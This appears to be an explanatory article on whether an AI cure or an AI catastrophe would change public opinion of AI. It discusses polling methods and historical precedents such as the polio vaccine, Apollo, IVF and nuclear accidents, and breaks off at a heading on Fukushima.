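# Whether Cures or Catastrophes Will Shape Public Opinion of AI, and What Single Events Have Done to Views of Other Technologies

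## What it means for an event to change public opinion

Public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) is what the general population, rather than the people who build or regulate the technology, thinks and feels about it. Researchers study it mostly through surveys. AI companies promise the public that the technology will soon cure cancer or most other diseases (the "cure promise"). Critics and some of the companies' own researchers warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control (the "extinction warning").

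AI cures and AI catastrophes are both still forecasts. In August 2026, as part of a dispute with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that an actual cure would win back public trust. Pollsters measure several different things as public opinion, and these do not always move together. A test of his claim, or of a similar claim about a disaster, therefore has to specify which poll answers would change, by how many percentage points, and for how long.

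### Five things that polls measure

The simplest kind of change is in awareness. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey report from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and that 96% knew at least a little. An event can hardly raise general awareness of AI much further, but it could make people aware of a particular danger or use.

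Some survey questions measure whether people expect AI to do good or harm. Pew asks whether AI will have a positive or a negative impact on society over the next 20 years; 40% said negative, and far fewer said positive. Expectations can differ sharply from one part of life to another. In a 2024 Pew survey, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2026), 44% of Americans expected AI to do good in medical care, but only 17% expected it to do good for the country as a whole. Many people who are pessimistic about AI already expect it to help doctors, so a cure might confirm what they believed about medicine without making them less pessimistic overall.

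Overall judgement is a person's view of whether a technology does more good or more harm. The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks almost exactly this about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% said more harm, 9% said more good and 52% said equal amounts of both. Pew's best-known question, whether the spread of AI makes people more concerned or more excited, is similar but measures a feeling rather than a judgement.

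People can think well of a technology without trusting those in charge of it, so trust is a separate matter. Pew asks how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop it responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. The overall rise was small because the parties moved in opposite directions. Lack of confidence rose 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so the answers probably have as much to do with who governs as with AI.

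The fifth measure is policy preference, together with its salience, meaning how much people think about an issue and how high they rank it among public problems. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a report on a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But people can state a preference on an issue they care little about. To gauge salience, pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem. If a majority wants regulation but never mentions AI in reply, politicians have little reason to hurry. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI is not front of mind for most people. When Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third were not sure,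 and Yam compared this group to undecided voters.

Gallup's surveys show that these measures don't always move together. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%. But from 2025 to 2026, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. A cure could likewise raise hopes for medicine without improving opinions of AI companies, and a disaster could lead people who already had the lowest possible opinion of AI to rank it as a more important public problem.

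### How a shift shows up in surveys

Pollsters usually measure a change in public opinion by repeating a question at intervals, in the same words and with a new sample each time, and comparing the percentages. Two samples will differ by chance alone, so the first step is to work out how large a difference chance can produce.

If two polls each question a random sample of 1,000 people and find support near 50%, their results must differ by about 4.4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rise from 50% to 53% after an accident could easily occur even if nobody had changed their mind. The standard error of a single poll (the typical size of the chance deviation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion who give an answer and *n* is the number of people sampled. For each of these polls, it is 1.58 points. About 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 standard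 errors of the true figure, or roughly 3 points either way. The difference between two polls includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.24 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.4.

Real polls need an even larger difference. Some groups are harder to reach than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. Weighting removes bias but widens the margin of error, as the Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains. Statisticians call this increase the design effect. If weighting raises the variance by half, the threshold rises from 4.4 points to 5.4, and if it doubles the variance, the threshold rises to 6.2. Subgroups need a larger difference because their samples are smaller. A poll of 1,000 yields about 160 people from a group that makes up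 15% or so of the population, and two samples of that size must differ by 11 points even before weighting.

The 95% convention also produces a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons where opinion hasn't changed. If someone checks one question for each of the five measures after an event and reports whichever one moved, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one "shift" by luck, assuming the five are independent. Pew Research Center advises readers to trust a series of polls over any pair, because a gradual rise across several surveys can be evidence of a real trend even when each step is within the margin of error.

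Repeated polls of this kind show only net change. If a cure made a tenth of the public hopeful and a simultaneous scandal made another tenth fearful, the totals would not change. A panel survey, which questions the same people again, shows both shifts and who changed their minds. However, some people drop out, and answering questions about AI may make those who remain think more about it. The word "panel" can mislead, because Pew and Gallup also use it for the standing pools of randomly recruited people from which they draw respondents, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The headline percentages from such a pool still show only the totals for each date.

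Sometimes an unexpected event happens while a survey is under way, and researchers can compare the people who answered before it with those who answered after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, traces the idea back at least to a 1969 journal article on opinion around the assassination of Martin Luther King. The paper's own example is the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris on 7 January 2015, which happened during the French interviews for the European Social Survey.

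The method assumes that only the event separates the earlier interviews from the later ones, and that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to what they would have answered anyway. Either assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Interviewers may finish one region before starting the next, so the earlier and later respondents live in different places. The 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so the national holiday might explain part of a change in political attitudes that week. Reactions to the event are harder to deal with. Ministers make statements, the opposition attacks or holds back, and newspapers choose a tone, so the survey measures the combined effect of the event and these reactions.

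Timing is the difficulty that matters most for AI. Muñoz and colleagues warn that comparing opinion before and after an event gives weaker evidence when an interested party chooses the date. Most accidents are unexpected, but a company that has found a cure chooses when to announce it and may have hinted at it for months. The effect of a disaster is therefore easier to measure than the effect of a success, whichever is larger.

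Even when an event is a real surprise, the standard methods too often find an effect where there is none. The preprint *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, in which there was no real effect to find, on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The standard methods produced false positives at more than double the intended 5% rate.

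### Trends and wording that pass for effects

Suppose concern about AI rises by one point a month for a year, for reasons unrelated to any single event. A pollster who asks in January and again in July will find a rise of six points, and an accident or any other event in April will look like the cause. Only several polls taken before the event can show that concern was already rising.

Whether opinion appears to have changed can depend on which polls are compared. When Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or good, 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. There is almost no difference between the first and last figures. But someone who saw only the last two could attribute the eight-point rise, which is too large to be chance in a sample of more than 3,000, to any event in the twelve months between them.

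Changes in a survey question also make its results harder to compare over time. Roser points out that when Pew first asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, in 2021, the question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which Pew later dropped. Pew still reports the answers as one trend. That seems defensible, since the share of concerned respondents was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, though a real change in opinion could have cancelled out an effect of the wording. Pew also changed how it asks about chatbots. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, but until 2026 Pew asked only people who had heard of the product, and in 2026 it asked about rival chatbots as well.

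Comparisons between pollsters are riskier still. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm, leaving 11% who gave neither answer. In May, Gallup found that only 9% thought AI does more good than harm, but half of its respondents chose a middle answer that Gallup had offered. The 25-point difference reflects the choice of answers, not a collapse in optimism.

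### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

Political scientists call this kind of event a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon introduced in a 1984 book on how problems reach the attention of governments. He meant a "crisis or disaster that comes along to call attention to the problem", but also a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites both this definition and a narrower one that Thomas Birkland, a co-author, proposed in 1997. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

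Birkland calls an event a "potential" focusing event because nobody can know beforehand whether it will have that effect. Many disasters don't lead to the mobilisation that puts an issue on the political agenda. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which isolated events tended not to create opportunities for new policy, while accumulated experience did. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change the law.

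A cure does not meet Birkland's definition, since it harms nobody. It could count as one of Kingdon's symbols, or as a focusing event in the wider sense of any sudden, widely known event that draws public and political attention to an issue. But new drugs usually go through years of trials, so a cure may not be sudden enough to meet even the wider definition. It resembles the epidemics that DeLeo and colleagues discuss in that knowledge builds up gradually, and people don't all hear the news on the same day.

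This literature is also mainly about attention. DeLeo and colleagues, for example, measured the effect of disease outbreaks by counting entries in the Congressional Record and stories in the New York Times. An event can raise both counts without changing anyone's overall judgement of a technology.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to American domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, a problem alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public and brings a euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much money a solution would cost and what sacrifices it would require from large groups that benefit from the status quo. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged,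 others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and the rest get bored, usually just as another issue is emerging. In the final stage, the problem enters a long period of reduced attention, with occasional revivals of interest. Average attention still stays higher than before the public discovered the problem, and the agencies and programmes created at the height of the alarm tend to survive.

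Downs thought that only some problems behave this way. They generally share three features to some degree: they hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population; the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful few; and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI may not fit this description. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that in June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. If most people came to feel that loss themselves, they would be less likely to get bored with the problem.

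Downs's cycle is an interpretation that he illustrated with cases but did not test against a series of polls. Birkland's work qualifies it by showing that an event can have lasting effects after the alarm fades. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. An event may therefore affect salience for months and the law for decades, and a poll taken in the first week is a poor guide to either effect.

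### How much data there is on AI

A good test of whether an event changed public opinion requires asking the same question often over many years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) identifies two of the few such series on AI, both run by the polling firm YouGov and updated only twice a year. One tracks how worried working Americans are that their jobs could be automated, and the other tracks whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. The review drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, so the shortage is of repeated questions more than of polls.

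Most of the evidence is also American, with some from Britain and the rest of Europe, and it generalizes poorly to other countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup polled, but that worry was high in the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37. People in those countries would start with different views of AI before a cure or a disaster, so American trends are weak evidence of how they would respond.

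## The polio vaccine, the Moon landing and the first IVF birth, 1955–1978

Other technologies have had successes that almost everyone heard about within days. Three of them came when Gallup and its rivals were regularly polling Americans: the Salk polio vaccine of 1955, the Moon landing of 1969, and the birth in 1978 of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Pollsters often changed their questions from one survey to the next, so the polls show large shifts in opinion more reliably than small ones.

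### The Salk vaccine

Polio is a viral disease that mostly struck children and could paralyse or kill them. The United States had more than 21,000 paralytic cases in 1952, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women’s Work* (2025). In a survey that year, Americans feared only nuclear annihilation more than polio, according to Gavi's *A 'new medical age'*. Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh developed a vaccine from virus killed with formaldehyde. In 1954, parents volunteered more than 1.8 million children for its trial. About 443,000 received at least one dose and more than 210,000 received a placebo, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *When the US was hit by polio and smallpox epidemics* (2021). Most of the others had no injection and served as a comparison group. Gallup found that more Americans knew about the trial than could give the president's full name.

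Many people who had heard of the vaccine were not yet convinced. In a May 1954 poll reported in Gallup's *New Vaccines Not Wildly Popular*, 53% thought the vaccine would work, 4% thought it would not, and the rest were unsure or did not know of it. Among those who had heard of it, 60% said they would take it themselves and 31% said they would not. People were more interested in vaccinating their children, with only 17% not interested, according to the blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 2* (2021), which draws on Gallup's original data.

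On 12 April 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. Church bells rang, and loudspeakers in shops, offices and factories carried the news (Michigan Public, 2021). Gallup interviewed parents within the week and found that 84% planned to have their children vaccinated and 5% did not. Refusals had been at 17% the year before, so even if the wording of the question differed, the fall suggests that the result won over many doubters. But Gallup polled parents during a national celebration, so 84% was probably a peak.

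### The Cutter incident

Fifteen days after the announcement, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, one of six manufacturers, recalled its vaccine. Some batches contained live virus because clumps of protein had shielded it from the formaldehyde meant to kill it. Vaccinated children developed polio and passed the virus to family and friends. On 8 May the surgeon general halted all polio vaccination until investigators could find the cause, Roos writes in a history of the episode.

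Accounts of the toll broadly agree on deaths and paralysis but differ widely on the number of cases. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports about 164 people paralysed and 10 dead. *The Cutter Incident* reports 200 children with some degree of paralysis, 10 deaths and 40,000 cases of polio in all, while *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports 70,000 mild cases. Mild polio is easy to mistake for other illnesses, which may explain why the estimates vary.

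Gallup questioned parents again on 12–17 May, days after the halt. It found that 79% of liberals still planned to vaccinate their children, along with 60% of conservatives and 67% of those who did not know which they were. The overall figure must therefore lie between 60% and 79%, which is 5 to 24 points lower than in April. Because the incident was a surprise and the two polls were only a month apart, this is unusually good evidence that a disaster lowered confidence, although some of the fall may have been the excitement of April wearing off.

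The decline did not last long among parents. The best evidence comes from a survey of 2,379 adults that the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago carried out between June and August 1955. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports that 17% of parents gave doubts or fears about the vaccine as a reason for not expecting their children to have it that year. About half of these, or 8% of all parents, seemed to lack any basic faith in it, and most of the others thought it might be safe later. Fear declined steadily over the summer. Among parents of children aged 6 to 9, the first group in line for the vaccine, the share who said that a child had already had it or would have it that year rose from 59% in interviews before 17 July to 72% in later ones. The later interviews included more people from large cities, which may explain part of the rise.

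Many parents knew of the danger. When NORC asked an open question about who or what had delayed the vaccine's delivery to people, more than four in ten respondents mentioned the faulty batches or the need for more testing. NORC called this an unusually high level of awareness for a news event.

Adults were slower to get the vaccine themselves. In January 1956, Gallup found that 45% of white respondents and 65% of black respondents intended to get it. Because the large majority of respondents were white, the overall figure was well below the 60% who had been willing in 1954, although intention is a stricter test than willingness. A year later, Gallup surveyed the public for the vaccine's sponsor, which was worried about low uptake. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021) breaks down the answers by education. In every group, around three-quarters approved of the vaccine without reservation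 and no more than 2% disapproved. Yet no more than 20% of any group had been vaccinated, including only 7% of those who had not finished high school. Of those who did not plan to be vaccinated, 73% still thought that all young adults should be. By 1957, low uptake was largely due to inertia, and approval of the vaccine did not reliably predict whether people would get it.

Other writers think the damage was greater. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* states that vaccination rates fell significantly worldwide and that the incident contributed to the shift towards Albert Sabin's oral vaccine. However, rates had to fall while the programme was suspended, and Sabin's vaccine had the separate advantage that people could swallow it instead of having an injection. The NORC interviews are better evidence of public feeling in the United States, because they record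 what people said at the time.

The Cutter incident may have had a more local effect. *A Vaccination Scar*, preliminary work by Fairley, Jones and Rosé, compared American counties that had a polio case from Cutter vaccine with counties that had none. Between 1968 and 1978, the Cutter counties were more likely to record at least one flu death among children under five and among people over 65. The paper found no clear difference for deaths from measles, mumps and rubella, or from diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. If parents had lost faith in vaccines in general, deaths from childhood diseases with long-established vaccines should have been more likely in the Cutter counties too. The Cutter batches went mostly to western and midwestern states, and the comparison can't rule out that these counties differed in other ways.

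### Why confidence recovered

The government could trace the disaster to a manufacturing fault and correct it. Vaccination resumed within weeks under stricter controls, and by mid-July officials had cleared a sizeable supply as free of live virus. No further outbreak followed among vaccinated children. NORC thought these events were consistent with the rise in parents' expectations over the summer. But according to *Epidemiological indicators*, officials never told the public that another manufacturer, Wyeth Laboratories, was responsible for 37 cases of polio. If people had known that two companies had made the same mistake, they might have been less willing to see it as one firm's failure.

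Newspapers also helped to keep people calm. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* examined New York Times coverage from April to June 1955 and found that it played down the problem. One story suggested that the children who fell ill might have caught polio before their injections, and another presented scientists as fixing politicians' mistakes. The Times quoted the official commission but no outside experts.

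Fear of the disease probably mattered more than the tone of the coverage. The danger from the vaccine had apparently passed, but polio returned every summer, and parents who refused the vaccine left their children exposed to an illness they had dreaded for years. This is an inference, since none of the surveys asked parents whether they had weighed the risks this way, but it fits the finding that adults, who were at less risk from polio, were much slower to get vaccinated.

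Historians often add that Americans trusted the vaccine's sponsor. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis raised money through the March of Dimes, to which millions of people sent small donations. According to Michigan Public, giving money made people feel they had a stake in the solution. A February 1954 poll quoted in Marist Poll's *Trust in Vaccines* lends this some support, as 29% said that people's financial contributions would deserve credit if polio were beaten.

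NORC's results weaken the explanation. When interviewers asked who had done most to develop the vaccine, only 23% mentioned the foundation, its campaigns or public donations, and almost a third did not know. Less than 0.5% blamed the foundation for the delays, compared with 6% who blamed Cutter and 9% who blamed the federal government. The foundation seems to have escaped blame because few people connected it with the vaccine at all. Knowing about its role did not make people more forgiving either. Among college-educated respondents who gave it credit for the vaccine, 65% blamed somebody for the delays, compared with 34% of the whole sample. These answers are not evidence that donors felt loyal to the vaccine, though they may well have.

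The Cutter incident did create one division. In April 1955, people who had voted for the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and for the Democrat Adlai Stevenson were equally likely to want the vaccine for their children. By early 1956, 54% of Stevenson's supporters and 45% of Eisenhower's intended to take it themselves, a far smaller gap than the later one over COVID-19 vaccines. The difference first appeared in May 1955, between liberals and conservatives, so people with different outlooks may have begun to disagree about the vaccine because of the disaster.

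### Sputnik and Apollo

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Popular histories often describe a panic in the United States, and US officials then thought there was one. Less than two weeks after the launch, a US Information Agency analysis, which NASA has since reproduced, referred to "near-hysteria" in the country.

The public appeared much calmer in the polls. Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, reviewed them a year later at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Gallup found that only half of its sample in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was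 behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days.

People did not learn much from the event either. In a Baltimore survey, about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was before the launch, and the proportion hardly changed afterwards, despite extensive popular science coverage in the newspapers. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington. Political leaders had judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage and what commentators wrote. Sputnik was a focusing event for them, but most of the public went on much as before. Opinion abroad changed more. Another document published by NASA describes a "revolutionary revision" in foreign estimates of Soviet power.

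Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, also had less public support in the 1960s than many people at NASA later believed. Launius (2003) collected the surviving polls in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* and found that, throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% of Americans said the government was spending too much on space. When pollsters asked whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, more than half were in favour only once, in October 1965. In a 1965 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 57% thought the money would be better spent on removing salt from seawater.

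In July 1969, when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon, 53% believed that Apollo was worth its cost. Launius found no other moment when a majority did. Nine months later, the polling firm Harris asked whether the landing had been worth four billion dollars a year for nine years. Only 39% said yes and 56% said no, according to The New Atlantis.

These two results suggest a fall of 14 points, but part of that probably comes from the wording, since people tend to answer less favorably when a question states the price. The month may also have mattered, because an explosion crippled the spacecraft Apollo 13 in April 1970, and anyone interviewed afterward would have had the dangers in mind.

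A fairer comparison is with an earlier Harris question that also gave the cost as $4 billion a year. SpaceRef's *Space Travel in the 21st Century* reports that in 1967, two years before the landing, 34% thought the space programme was worth that much and 54% did not. By 1970, support had risen by five points and opposition by two. The questions were not identical, because the 1967 wording, given in the National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), covered exploration of "other planets and outer space" as well as the Moon. Even so, the landing, which people around the world watched live, seems to have barely changed the public's view of the programme's value.

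The landing also did not create public demand for a follow-up mission. In July 1969, more Americans opposed paying for a human mission to Mars than supported it, and Launius found the same in every later poll on the subject up to 1999. He argues that the United States went to the Moon because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and that the public went along with this but was never enthusiastic about the cost.

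In polls between 1978 and 1999, more than 70% of Americans had a favourable impression of the space programme, even though many of them would have preferred to spend the money on something else. In 1997, Americans guessed on average that NASA received 20% of the federal budget, when it actually received less than 1%. Some of those who said that space cost too much were therefore objecting to a much larger sum than the government was spending.

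### Louise Brown and "test-tube babies"

Before 1978, IVF was experimental and had produced no children, and the research alarmed many people. Critics included theologians, politicians and some prominent scientists. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* reported in 1978 that a 1975 federal order had barred the US government from funding the research without approval from a national ethics board, which the government did not set up until 1978. Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will".

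Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Two national polls followed within a fortnight, and the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted both in the appendix to its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Gallup interviewed people on 4–7 August and found that 93% of Americans had heard of the birth. Its interviewers explained the procedure, gave one reason to oppose it (it was "not natural") and one to favour it (it let a couple have a child when they otherwise could not), and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. Respondents favoured it by 60% to 27%, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they needed to.

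Harris questioned 1,501 women on 4–6 August and found them more hesitant. 52% approved of IVF, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Yet 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, which means that many women who did not say they approved of IVF were still willing to let others use it.

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from these figures. Reason presents IVF as a technology that the public feared until it worked, and expects people to eventually accept gene editing in the same way. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls this a rewriting of history, arguing that the public first reacted to the birth with fascination and approval. Both accounts depend on the poll Gallup took after the birth, which didn't measure what people had thought a month earlier.

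The 1969 figure doesn't fill the gap, because it is nine years older and comes from a different question. Someone could believe that IVF was against God's will and still think that infertile couples should be free to try it. Many of the women in the Harris survey similarly treated their own approval and other people's access as separate matters. The procedure was also hypothetical in 1969, and "test-tube baby" may have suggested a child grown entirely in a laboratory.

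Opinion could have been shifting before the birth simply because younger generations were replacing older ones. In August 1978, 71% of adults under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over. If this was a lasting difference between generations, and young adults had replaced older ones in about a fifth of the adult population since 1969, support would have risen by only about five points (a fifth of the 24-point gap) without anyone changing their mind. Attitudes to religion and reproduction were also changing in those years.

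The birth probably did persuade some people, because it eased a practical worry. Kiefer notes in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that doctors had debated whether the procedure could produce a normal baby, and Louise Brown was healthy. But in the Harris survey, 63% of women still wanted to prohibit the procedure until further testing had established its effect on birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available at once.

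Women also objected to IVF for reasons other than safety. Among those who disapproved, 47% said that it was unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. Many who approved wanted limits. Three-quarters would allow it only after every other method had failed, and just 22% thought it should be available to single women who could not have children. Women were split over whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, with 45% in favour and 40% against. Catholic women opposed this by 48% to 39%.

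Acceptance of IVF kept growing, but people continued to disagree about embryos. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. A Gallup poll in May 2024, summarised by Illinois Baptist, found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. In the same poll, 49% thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos and 43% thought it wrong. The 1978 question covered only women and asked what doctors should be allowed to do, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2024 question about embryos, but the balance of opinion was similar 46 years later. The success of IVF made people more comfortable with the procedure by showing that it worked, but it could not settle the disagreement about the moral status of embryos.

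### Spectacle and personal benefit

The Salk vaccine and IVF each offered something a person might one day need, whereas hundreds of millions of people could watch Apollo but almost none could use it. Pollsters could therefore ask parents whether they would vaccinate their children and couples whether they would try IVF, but the only personal question they could ask about Apollo was whether taxpayers had got their money's worth.

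In the IVF polls, people with more to gain were more favourable. Harris found that 28% of American women had either tried for a year without becoming pregnant or been told by a doctor that they would have trouble. Approval was 61% among women whose difficulty was due to a problem of their own and 66% among women who planned to have children, compared with 52% among all women. However, women who plan to have children are mostly young, and young people were more favourable anyway. Gallup found that even among Americans aged 50 and over, very few of whom would ever use IVF, 47% were in favour of it.

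Part of the contrast with Apollo comes from the questions pollsters asked. Most of the women Harris polled would have made IVF available to married couples, but when asked about spending federal money on research into test-tube babies, 50% were opposed and 42% in favour. Similarly, NASA was popular but its budget was not. Nobody seems to have asked Americans in 1955 whether the polio vaccine had been worth what it cost. Much of the money had come from voluntary donations, so few people had reason to resent the expense.

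The vaccine and IVF also kept benefiting people after the news coverage faded. By the mid-1960s, the United States often had fewer than 100 new polio cases a year, according to American Heritage's *1955 50 Years Ago*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* credits this decline with making the public more willing to accept vaccines in general. Kiefer counts more than a million IVF babies by 2003, so many people knew a family that IVF had helped. Such repeated experience could plausibly build more lasting approval than any announcement, although no panel survey tested this.

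Apollo suggests that people can value a technology without benefiting from it personally. According to HuffPost, majorities had come to see the Moon landing as worth the cost and effort by the 1980s, and they have done so ever since. Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?* that just after the Artemis II launch in 2026, Americans said by 62% to 34% that the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs. Few of them had received any new benefit from Apollo since 1970, but its annual bills had stopped and a growing share of the public was too young to have paid them.

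## Nuclear accidents and the loss of Challenger, 1979–2011

Support for nuclear power fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although it killed nobody. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, seven people died in front of television cameras, but support for the shuttle held up. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how the public will react, and people's existing views of the technology seem to have mattered more.

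### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many residents left the area, but little radiation escaped. Americans had been fairly favourable to nuclear power until then. In a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll, quoted in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48% wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not. When Cambridge Reports later asked about the accident, 42% said it made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it made no difference.

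The 42% doesn't measure how many people changed sides, because both a lifelong opponent and a supporter who had become slightly less keen could truthfully give that answer. Repeated polls are a better guide, and they showed a smaller shift. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, more people still favoured building plants than opposed it, though by a narrower margin than before. One reason it gives is that people could interpret the accident in two ways. Existing supporters of nuclear power could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

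Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected three decades of American polls in a 1994 article, which Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) summarise in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*. Support was high throughout the 1960s, began to fall in the mid-1970s, and gave way to an anti-nuclear majority in the 1980s. Three Mile Island reinforced this trend but did not start it. Negative stories about nuclear technology had already overtaken positive ones in the American press by the late 1960s.

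According to research cited by Bauer and colleagues, support for nuclear power rose in France and Sweden after Three Mile Island, while the accident strengthened the case against it in the United States. The effect apparently depended on how far each country's debate had advanced.

Trust in the industry may have fallen more than support for the technology. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of the survey data, reports that trust in the industry reached an all-time low after the accident.

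### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout spread over much of Europe. Bauer and colleagues compared changes in public opinion after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, using a database of polls from 1977 to 2016. For each country and year, they calculated the share of people with an opinion on nuclear power who favoured it. In the median country, this share fell about three times as much after Chernobyl as after Three Mile Island, and twice as much as after Fukushima. The comparison is rough because it covers 11 countries for Three Mile Island, 17 for Chernobyl and 32 for Fukushima, and the database combines differently worded questions.

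In Europe, opposition jumped and then fell back towards its long-term trend, but support did not return to its pre-accident level. Attitudes changed more in places that received more fallout. In Sweden, the effect was stronger among farmers and pregnant women, who had particular reasons to fear contaminated land and food.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different samples. For *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), the psychologist Bas Verplanken instead questioned the same Dutch people in three rounds, before and after the accident. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident became more closely related to their overall attitude to nuclear energy. According to Bauer and colleagues, the image of catastrophe and an association with nuclear bombs became predominant among those questioned. Besides making people less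 favourable on average, Chernobyl seems to have led them to give more weight to the worst case.

Another panel survey, *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, followed 286 people through five rounds of questions between December 1986 and October 1988. Individual attitudes were considerably less stable than the group average. Some of this movement was probably inconsistent answering, which every panel survey picks up. If that were the whole explanation, supporters and opponents of nuclear power should have been about equally unstable, but supporters changed more and were more ambivalent about its risks and benefits.

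People also interpreted Chernobyl through the politics of their own country. *Nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* surveyed 840 university students in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands during the month after the accident. Their reactions were strongly related to their attitudes on other nuclear issues in their own countries, and more conservative students were more supportive of nuclear power. Because the students were surveyed only after the accident, the results can't show how much their earlier attitudes shaped their reactions or how much the accident changed their attitudes.

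### Fukushima and the problem of remembered opinions

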